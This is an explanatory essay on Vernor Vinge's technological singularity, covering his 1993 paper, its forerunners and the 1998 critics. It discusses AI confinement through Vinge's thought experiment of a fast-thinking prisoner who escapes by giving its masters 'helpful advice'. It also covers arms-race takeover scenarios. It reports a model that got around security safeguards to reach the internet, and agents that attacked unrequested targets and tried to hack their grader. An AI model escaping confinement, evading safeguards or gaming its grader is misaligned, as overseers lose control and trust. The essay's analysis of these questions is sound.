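# Vernor Vinge on the Technological Singularity and the End of the Human Era

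## What Vinge meant by the singularity

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction writer who introduced the idea of the technological singularity, the point at which technology creates minds more intelligent than human ones and the future stops following any pattern that people know. Born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, he taught at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000, then left to write full-time. Three of his novels won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, according to the trade magazine Locus' obituary, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

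Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He began by forecasting that within thirty years humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Superhuman intelligence here means a mind that surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative respect, whether it is a machine, an enhanced human or a network. The post-human era is the period in which humans are no longer the most capable minds. Vinge counted human extinction among its possible outcomes, but it is not part of the definition.

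### From the stories to the paper

Vinge came to the idea through fiction, starting with enhanced minds. In the notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, as an early story of intelligence amplification (IA), his term for raising natural intelligence through computers, networks or direct links to the brain. In the story, a link to a computer gives a chimpanzee human intelligence and access to the US government's records, and it escapes from the laboratory. The officials in charge decide never to try the procedure on a person, since a human with the same link might be able to conquer the world. Then they learn that the Soviet Union plans to enhance one of its leaders, and they fear that they will have to follow. Vinge later gave this kind of rivalry as the reason no ban could hold.

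Vinge turned from brains to networks in "True Names" (1981), a novella whose hackers meet in an early version of cyberspace, where one participant seeks absolute power over the world. Vinge later cited the novella for the more technical point that a program equal to a human mind might run on hardware much weaker than a brain, if its makers accepted that it would think very slowly.

The term dates from 1982, when Vinge was on a scientific panel and it occurred to him that things would become very different soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. He told this story to *Locus* in 2001, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints it beside a passage from the column he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction,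 and a bibliography*, Vinge called that column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change that nobody could see beyond, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He also complained, as a writer, that anyone who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

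*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) dealt with the difficulty by leaving the event out. Its characters travel forward inside stasis fields, bubbles in which time stands still. Those who come out after a certain date in the twenty-third century find no people on Earth. The clues fit both an alien attack and humanity's passage to some new level of existence, and the characters cannot establish which occurred. Travellers who entered their bubbles late have far better technology than those who entered early, and among the last to enter, even a small difference in date matters. The reader can therefore see progress speeding up until the disappearance.

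### The definition and its neighbours

Vinge's 1993 paper defines the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, considered as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The new minds cause existing models of the future to fail. Without such minds, he wrote, there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. A world could have splendid machines in every home and digital signal processing good enough to pass for analog, but it would not have reached the singularity unless something in it "woke up" as a mind beyond the human.

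Vinge uses the word "essence" a little loosely. In one place he says that the essence of the singularity is superhumanity, and in another that it is the "intellectual runaway", in which new minds build still better ones. Superhumanity could arrive without the runaway, since a superhuman mind might find it very hard to improve itself. Vinge did not dwell on this case because he expected the first such mind to lead to the runaway, but his definition requires only that a superhuman mind exist.

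In his 2005 talk, Vinge traced the name "singularity" to mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite there. For example, the function |x|, the distance of a number from zero, is finite everywhere, but its graph has a corner at zero, where it has no definite slope. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. He had put this more strongly in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University excerpts in its collection of predictions, when he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable".

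An exponential curve is smooth and finite at every date, however steep it becomes, so steady improvement in computers would not by itself produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. Vinge uses the trend in computing to help estimate when the singularity will happen, but in his account its cause is the creation of minds more intelligent than humans.

Vinge did not claim to be the first to apply the word "singularity" to technological progress. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial by von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam, recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in Ulam's paraphrase, and it directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. It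 does not mention thinking machines. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress too advanced to follow, which would produce a similar loss of foresight from a different cause. That reading seems fair, though the remark is too short to settle what von Neumann had in mind.

The British statistician I. J. Good came much closer. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

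Vinge accepted this reasoning and said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway. But Good's explosion starts from a machine, while Vinge's singularity could equally start from an enhanced human or a network. Good also wrote that the survival of man depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention man need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

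For a future in which the singularity never comes, Vinge turned to the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* argued that progress brings about its own end. As the Caltech professors Dickerson and Delbruck explained in their reviews of the book, economic insecurity gives people the drive to master the world, and that drive produces progress. Progress then brings security, and children who grow up secure no longer acquire the drive. Within a few decades, acceleration gives way to a comfortable standstill. Dickerson doubted this, pointing out that after the invention of farming, the surplus fed artisans and then cities, and most people did not settle into idleness.

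Vinge took his end state from Stent but gave it a different cause. In his version, hardware growth levels off because engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex design work, so Dickerson's point about human motives does not apply to it. The result would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Vinge also noted that Stent himself had said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections, so the two agreed on how much such intelligence would matter but differed over whether to expect it.

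### The argument

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce a superhuman mind:

- Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between computers and people may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
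- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

In 2005 he added a fifth route to superhuman intelligence, the success of very fine-grained distributed systems. He grouped the routes through networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification (IA), which he thought was probably easier than pure AI. The merits of IA as a policy are part of the question of control.

He offered the number of paths as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to succeed. How much this adds depends on whether the paths can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a 30 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, it remains 30 per cent. Vinge's account is closer to the second case. In the 1993 paper, the first three paths depend in large part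 on better computer hardware. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes he had added in 2003, wrote that biology, the fourth path, also depends on it indirectly, so a long stall in computing would hurt all four at once.

Vinge's next premise was that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly thereafter. He gave no separate argument for this, perhaps because the hardware trend seemed to support it, since a program that matches a person this year will at least run faster on the computers of a few years later. The main dispute in 1993 was over whether people could build a human-level machine at all. Vinge acknowledged that the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that machine minds were not practical, and he granted that if they were right, there might never be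 a singularity.

Vinge also claimed that superhuman minds would make progress much faster, and he argued this by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variant in the living world, which "acts as its own simulator". Humans can run the trial in their heads, so someone who pictures a rotten branch breaking does not have to fall. Vinge reckoned that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Superhuman minds would also work on creating still more intelligent ones, on a still shorter time scale.

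The analogy is good evidence that a faster way of testing ideas can transform the pace of change, because it has happened once, but it is weaker evidence about how much faster the next step would be. People who plan a bridge still have to build it to see whether it stands, and superhuman minds would also have to test some of their ideas in the world and wait for the results.

### The forecast and the hardware behind it

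Vinge stated the forecast in two forms. The first was "within thirty years" of 1993, or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, and a forecast can't be proven wrong if its deadline keeps moving. So Vinge added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This second version is more careful and allows seven more years. He attached no probability to either.

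He based the dates largely on the trend in computer hardware, which had followed what he called an amazingly steady curve for decades. Projecting a date from that trend also requires an estimate of how much more powerful computers must become to match the brain. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and the participants disagreed about the size of this gap. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion.

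Vinge gave no doubling time. If computing capacity doubles every 18 months, a gap of *k* orders of magnitude takes 1.5 × log₂(10ᵏ) years to close, or about five years per order of magnitude.

| View at the 1992 workshop | Gap to the brain | Doublings needed | Years | Parity reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic minority | up to 3 orders of magnitude | 10 | 15 | by 2007 |
| Majority, following Moravec | about 2 to 8 orders (worked back from the years) | 7 to 27 | 10 to 40 | 2002 to 2032 |
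| Pessimistic minority | up to 10 orders of magnitude | 33 | 50 | by 2042 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, enormous disagreements about the brain's computing power become modest disagreements about dates. The two minority estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but the dates they imply are only 35 years apart. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounted that he first put the brain at a trillion operations per second, then at ten trillion in *Mind Children*, which Vinge used, and later at a hundred trillion. That hundredfold increase delays the predicted date by only ten years.

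Which computer one counts also matters. Moravec noted that by the early 2000s several supercomputers could exceed ten trillion operations per second, whereas he had expected a $10,000 machine to reach that speed only by about 2020 or 2030. Those dates are close to the two ends of the majority's range.

Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain, not at parity. The dates in the table are therefore early limits for the AI path. If neurons were as powerful as the pessimists suggested, he thought hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s, before hardware matched the brain, and leave the world in Stent's golden age rather than just delay the singularity by fifty years.

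Ten years later, in his notes of 2003, he decided that this passage had missed the strongest objection. People might get all the raw computing power they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If that were true, each doubling of the hardware would add a fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear gains in software. A thousandfold improvement in hardware, or about ten doublings, would add only ten of these increments. He advised readers to watch how large software projects fared and how well engineers could apply biological models to massively parallel systems. He still thought 2005 to 2030 a reasonable range for the singularity's arrival. In 2005 he called the singularity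 "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe, and added that the singularity could itself be one.

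## Prevention, confinement and the end of the human era

In his 1993 paper, subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, Vinge asked whether people could avoid the singularity and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive it. He thought that if the singularity was technically possible, people could not avoid it. He also rejected two ways of keeping a superhuman machine safe, confining it and building rules into it.

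### Why a ban would fail

Vinge wrote that progress toward the singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one merely ensures that someone else gets it first. His example of a ban came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which the law forbids machines that copy the human mind.

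This argument fits awkwardly with Vinge's belief, against Good, that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool. If so, the state that builds one first gains nothing by it, and a government that fully understood this would have no reason to race. The argument still holds because it covers every advance in automation, including the many that come before a superhuman machine. Those earlier advances do help whoever makes them, and Vinge expected the decisive one to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved. A government might want to stop just short of it but not know where that point was.

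Vinge described the military version in 1998, in his replies to comments on the singularity that the economist Robin Hanson had collected from writers and researchers. He agreed with Anders Sandberg that wars and physical disasters would probably do little to slow technical progress. He thought a hard takeoff (a transition to superhuman intelligence within hours or days) during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states with military programmes, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, the race speeds up, and both sides take very big chances in its final hours, which Vinge wrote "might be a real extinction event".

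Each state in this scenario accepts the danger, even if it does not want it, because it cannot count on the other to hold back. The scenario therefore depends as much on trust as on the value of superintelligence. An agreement that both sides could verify would change what each has to fear. Vinge did not discuss such an agreement; he wrote about laws and customs, which bind only the people who adopt them.

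Events in late 2026 offer a partial test. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intent. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised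 internet access. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause shows that competition still leaves a leading company some room to hold back, which counts against the most sweeping reading of Vinge. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, which is close to Vinge's own reasoning.

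The delay also seems to have very little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explained that this estimate assumes pretraining is delayed while other research continues, and that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland expected this wait to have a larger effect if it is maintained throughout the takeoff, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

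These are outputs of a forecasting model, not measurements of what the delay has done. If they are roughly right, one company gains little by postponing one stage of its work while its rivals carry on. That result doesn't apply to a binding agreement, which would restrain the rivals too.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, used illustrative numbers to explain why a company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it builds the technology quickly, and 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping alone is then the worse choice. Under a binding agreement, though, the alternative to racing is that everyone goes slowly, and these numbers don't include the chance of that going well, which a company also can't discover by pausing alone.

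Nobody had run that test by early December 2026. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic could do this alone, and he considered it key to verifying any promise to slow down. Common limits on the pace of progress would need the cooperation of other companies and some help from government, and a worldwide arrangement would need the cooperation of rival states. Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September. It is voluntary, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering making it binding.

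Even a binding American rule would not apply to China. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. Vinge's argument applies quite well to a company or country acting alone, but it does not show that rivals could never reach and enforce an agreement.

### The prisoner who thinks a million times faster

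If people cannot prevent such machines, they might be able to confine them. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed something like this in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines would arrive soon and threaten the human position, but thought that physical confinement or rules would let people examine the machines' results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

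Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are confined to your house, with limited data access to the outside and to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that you would escape within a few years, as you experience them, by giving your masters "helpful advice" that had your release as a side effect.

One hour for the masters is a million hours, or about 114 years, for the prisoner. The prisoner could plan for five years in less than three minutes of outside time.

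Speed helps the prisoner less in conversation. If the masters take one minute to reply to a message, the prisoner waits almost two years for the answer, and waiting reveals nothing about the masters that they have not let through. The prisoner therefore has enormous time to think but may have little information to work with. The argument also depends on the masters acting on advice they cannot fully check. They could refuse all advice, but then they would have no use for the prisoner. The thought experiment supports the narrower claim that the more use people make of a confined mind, the less they can rely on the confinement. Vinge made the broader claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", which one imagined case cannot prove.

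Vinge called this kind of mind, which thinks like a human but much faster, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. At the prisoner's rate, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would presumably still not understand how a lock works. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

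The dog example also shows that speed frees a prisoner only if that kind of mind could eventually think of a way out. A human-quality mind with human jailers plausibly could, since people do sometimes talk others into letting them go. Vinge's case against confinement therefore needed only weak superhumanity. He thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on this weaker model, but that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

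### Rules, values and the price of safety

Drexler's other suggestion was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws governing the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version. He still found the prospect wonderful, because a willing servant with a thousand times your abilities could satisfy your every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left over.

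This objection claims that making a machine safer makes it less capable, and that competition puts anyone who uses the safer machine at a disadvantage. The second claim depends on the case against bans, because a rule that bound all the competitors would remove that disadvantage.

Amodei disputes the second part even without such a rule. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces push others to copy them. When job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he writes, those companies become much more interested in it. He also grants that a race to the bottom is real, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety induces others to race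 too. If both effects are real, Vinge's conclusion depends on which is stronger.

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people could predict something about the world after the singularity. He wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not change its most fundamental values. He rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and choose a worthier goal, because that would be at most a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it.

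If Bostrom is right, safety need not reduce a machine's abilities in the way Vinge supposed. A rule stops a machine from doing something it would otherwise do. A machine that already shares its makers' goals would not need such a rule, so it could use all its abilities and still be safe for its makers.

The difficulty then lies in the words "unless they made a serious mistake". Bostrom does not explain in his reply how to give a machine the intended values or how to check that it has them before it becomes powerful. A machine that never changes its fundamental values, as he describes, would also keep the wrong ones. A machine can also end up with a bad goal that nobody chose. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that Amodei discussed in September 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader that evaluated their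 performance.

Bostrom's answer also does not cover makers who are not benevolent. A machine that keeps a tyrant's values is safe only for the tyrant. Competition is also a problem, because each advance in Vinge's arms race leaves the two states less time to check a machine's values.

### What the end of the human era covers

Vinge thought the post-human era could be "pretty bad" if the singularity could be neither prevented nor confined. He listed physical extinction as one possibility. He also borrowed Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments with such powerful tools might decide they no longer needed citizens.

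Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest outcome. Humans treat animals in many different ways, and superhuman minds might likewise find various uses for human-level minds. Some might run inside autonomous devices or handle the lower functions of a larger mind. Those that only processed signals would be "more like whales than humans". Others might be very human-like, but so single-mindedly devoted to a task that they would be put in a mental hospital today. Perhaps none would be flesh and blood, but they could be the closest thing left to humanity.

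Vinge countered this with the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing about it sometime in the 1960s but could not find the source. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule because its payoff is so hard to state. Someone who treats an equal well can hope for a return, but a mouse cannot repay a human, and a being superior to humans may never learn how the mouse was treated. Vinge suggested that if people could follow the rule, that might indicate something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. It would be modest evidence, since people's kindness comes from a particular evolutionary history that a machine would not share.

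Humans and superhumans might also live side by side. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen compared the relationship to that between humans and bacteria, and Vinge replied that bacteria are indeed undominated. He added that superhuman minds might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but that unfortunately "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck where people live. He also did not expect people to keep much control over such minds. The writer Gregory Benford had argued that superhumans would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power, and Vinge replied that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

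In the best case Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. People could live as long as the universe lasted. But after a few thousand years, a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live much longer it would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with the mind it had once been.

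Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves to suit a problem. That would weaken the idea of a separate, lasting self. So the human era could end without anybody dying, and he thought the result too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

Vinge made the hopeful case more fully in "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", an essay for the 1996 British national science fiction convention that he attached to his 1998 replies. Many people fear the post-human era because they picture evolution as a struggle in which the losers die. But bacteria exchange genetic material directly, even across very different types, so losers as well as winners often contribute to later solutions. Vinge compared them to a library holding some four billion years of answers. Business corporations can grow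 or shrink, and they also compete mainly through knowledge, which can survive the loser's defeat.

Vinge imagined the post-human world as a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds would form to work on very hard problems and later break into smaller ones, some perhaps human-sized. Competition would be a kind of sharing in which the losers still took part.

The analogies suggest that knowledge would survive, but they offer less reassurance about individuals. A bacterium whose genes live on in another has still died, and a company can absorb a rival's methods while dismissing its staff. The analogies also assume minds that can quickly exchange parts of themselves. People connected to the network only by speech and typing would have little to exchange, and Vinge did not explain what would ensure that they remained part of it. He admitted that this world would still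 be frightening because it undermines the idea of a persistent self, but he thought it need not be cruel.

### Amplifying people instead of replacing them

Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable, but that people could try to shape it by setting better initial conditions. They would be the ones to initiate it, and even small actions at the start could have large effects. This led him to intelligence amplification (IA).

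IA looked easier to Vinge than pure AI because humans already embody solutions to the hardest development problems. Extending a person starts with a working mind, so it doesn't require first figuring out what a mind is, as building one from nothing would. People were also making progress on IA without calling it that, since every improvement in their access to information adds something to natural intelligence. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence.

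Several of his proposals needed only an ordinary computer science department. Programs could already beat almost all humans at chess, so he suggested letting human-computer teams into some tournaments, which might encourage IA research as computer entries had encouraged AI research. He wanted decision-support systems in which the program informs the user and the user guides it in equal measure. He thought group software should treat a team as a "combination organism" and separate each member's expertise from their ego. He meant this for project teams and warned that in politics the same software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

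Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list and might produce the singularity first. He argued that the computer systems of the day would already break under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where people helped one another keep their systems running.

Direct links to the nervous system were further off. Vinge started with artificial limbs, since engineers could already make devices that carried signals from nerves to silicon. A link into the brain at only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but this would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a link without giving up any existing pathway would be harder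 still. He therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose developing brains might grow around the connection.

Vinge had hoped that this survey would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but he was sure only that people should consider the proposals and that they might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". An internet that woke up together with all of humanity would avoid creating such an elite, but he noted that some people could see even that as a nightmare.

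His argument about competition also raises a problem for IA. A human-computer team beats a computer alone only while the person contributes something the computer lacks. If machines catch up, the person slows the team down, and the same competitive pressure that defeats bans and safety rules would favour removing the person. IA might still slow the transition, but it would keep humans involved only as long as they were useful or the machines chose to keep them.

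## Whether the future beyond it can be known, and Yudkowsky's answer

Vinge held that humans cannot understand or predict a world led by superhuman minds, though he sometimes made the claim less strongly. In the 1993 paper, he wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. He liked to compare humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. In 1998 he defended a milder version, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Under this version, people could still know something about the post-human world, though less than they are used to knowing about the future.

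### A writer's problem

The claim began when Vinge tried to follow "Bookworm, Run!", his story about an enhanced chimpanzee, with a sequel of sorts about the first enhanced human. John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with the passage from Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* in which he recounts this. Vinge concluded that history would become similarly hard to foresee once such minds existed.

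An author can easily give a character a faster ship, but a character more intelligent than the author needs ideas the author can't come up with. A forecaster has an easier job, because a forecast can state how things turn out without including those ideas. Campbell's letter is therefore better evidence that people cannot foresee the details than that they cannot foresee anything.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which shared the Hugo Award in 1993, avoided the problem by changing the laws of physics. The novel divides the galaxy into Zones of Thought, and how intelligent anything can be depends on which zone it is in. Near the galactic centre, in the Unthinking Depths, only minimal intelligence is possible. Around them lies the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, where human minds work but true artificial intelligence and faster-than-light travel do not. Both are possible in the next region,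 the Beyond. Superintelligent Powers live in the outermost region, the Transcend, and civilisations that reach the singularity move there. The novel can therefore tell human-scale stories about human-level characters, even though its galaxy also contains godlike beings.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge called the Zones a "playing field" on which he could try out possibilities. In his Slow Zone stories, he explores a future with no singularity, in which technical progress levels off within a few hundred years and people remember the present as the "era of failed dreams".

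The villain is the Blight, a superintelligence that human researchers accidentally wake in an ancient archive. It takes over their laboratory, then whole civilisations, and controls the minds of the people in them. Another Power, Old One, builds a human agent who can't tell whether his memories are real. The agent destroys the Blight with a countermeasure smuggled out of the laboratory. The countermeasure pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years and kills trillions. Readers see what the Powers do but learn little about how they think. The characters don't know whether the Zones are natural, and Vinge later gave the Zones as an example of an intelligence that people might mistake for a force of nature.

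### The critics of 1998

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine one idea closely. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them all. Good, Stent and Drexler were invited but did not contribute. The discussion continued, open to anyone, from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits.

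Vinge noticed that these critics mostly objected to unknowability, whereas earlier ones had mostly doubted human-level machines.

Nick Bostrom pointed out that the strong claim means both that people know little about the post-human world and that they cannot learn more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not tell which present actions lead to which results. The claim could still be true, but it is hard to reconcile with Vinge's advice to set better initial conditions, which assumes that some conditions predictably lead to better outcomes.

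Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere that grows at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. Since he expected such minds to keep their makers' values, he suggested that the future might follow one of a few "tracks", each leading to a universe arranged to suit a particular value. People might know that the track leads to a universe with the most pleasure possible, for example, and still not know what that universe would look like or how it would feel to live there.

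Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish can't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, and that humans crossed that line when they acquired general language. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of ideas. He added that even a rather stupid computer program can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, compared humans and superhumans to computers with different speeds and memories, which have far more in common with each other than with a wristwatch.

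This is a good answer to the idea that humans can't, in principle, understand superhuman thoughts, but it helps less in practice. An explanation that takes a thousand years to follow is no use to someone who must act this week, and superhuman minds might not bother to explain. Sullivan himself acknowledged that some ideas might have too many parts for a human to hold in memory.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction only requires finding some futures likelier than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence justified a high probability. Science also already excludes some futures for any mind. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can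 copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that no conventional computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value.

People can therefore learn about the limits of future technology before anyone invents it. But Nielsen was unsure how much they could say about future politics, economics or society, which is where most of the interesting questions are.

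On the email list, Finney (1998) considered how well insects predict humans. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals, including some people who would have caught it. Lice and fleas have thrived on humans. Each insect has a crude model of the world that works at its own level of detail, so people might also predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. Such crude models would still miss some dangers, just as a butterfly's model covers the person with the net but not the company that drains the marsh.

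Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that the mild claim was still very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but could draw on vastly better unconscious processing. It would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He thought people could imagine this fairly well, because most of what happens in their own minds is probably unconscious too.

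Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people thinking past a certain point. *Re: The Singularity*, an exchange on the Extropians list that July, gives his complaint some support. One participant did not see how anyone "who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about the future entity, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke such fans. Vinge did not quite do so, but he replied that speculating was fun and, in a soft takeoff (a transition that takes years), would be "a matter of life and death".

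When Vinge joined the list discussion, he restated only the mild claim and the plausibility of superhuman intelligence, and said that these left completely open what the post-human world would be like. Hanson gave up on his focused debate. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come once there were superhumans. The complaint is a little harsh but has some merit. The mild claim is easy to defend partly because it does not specify which predictions will fail.

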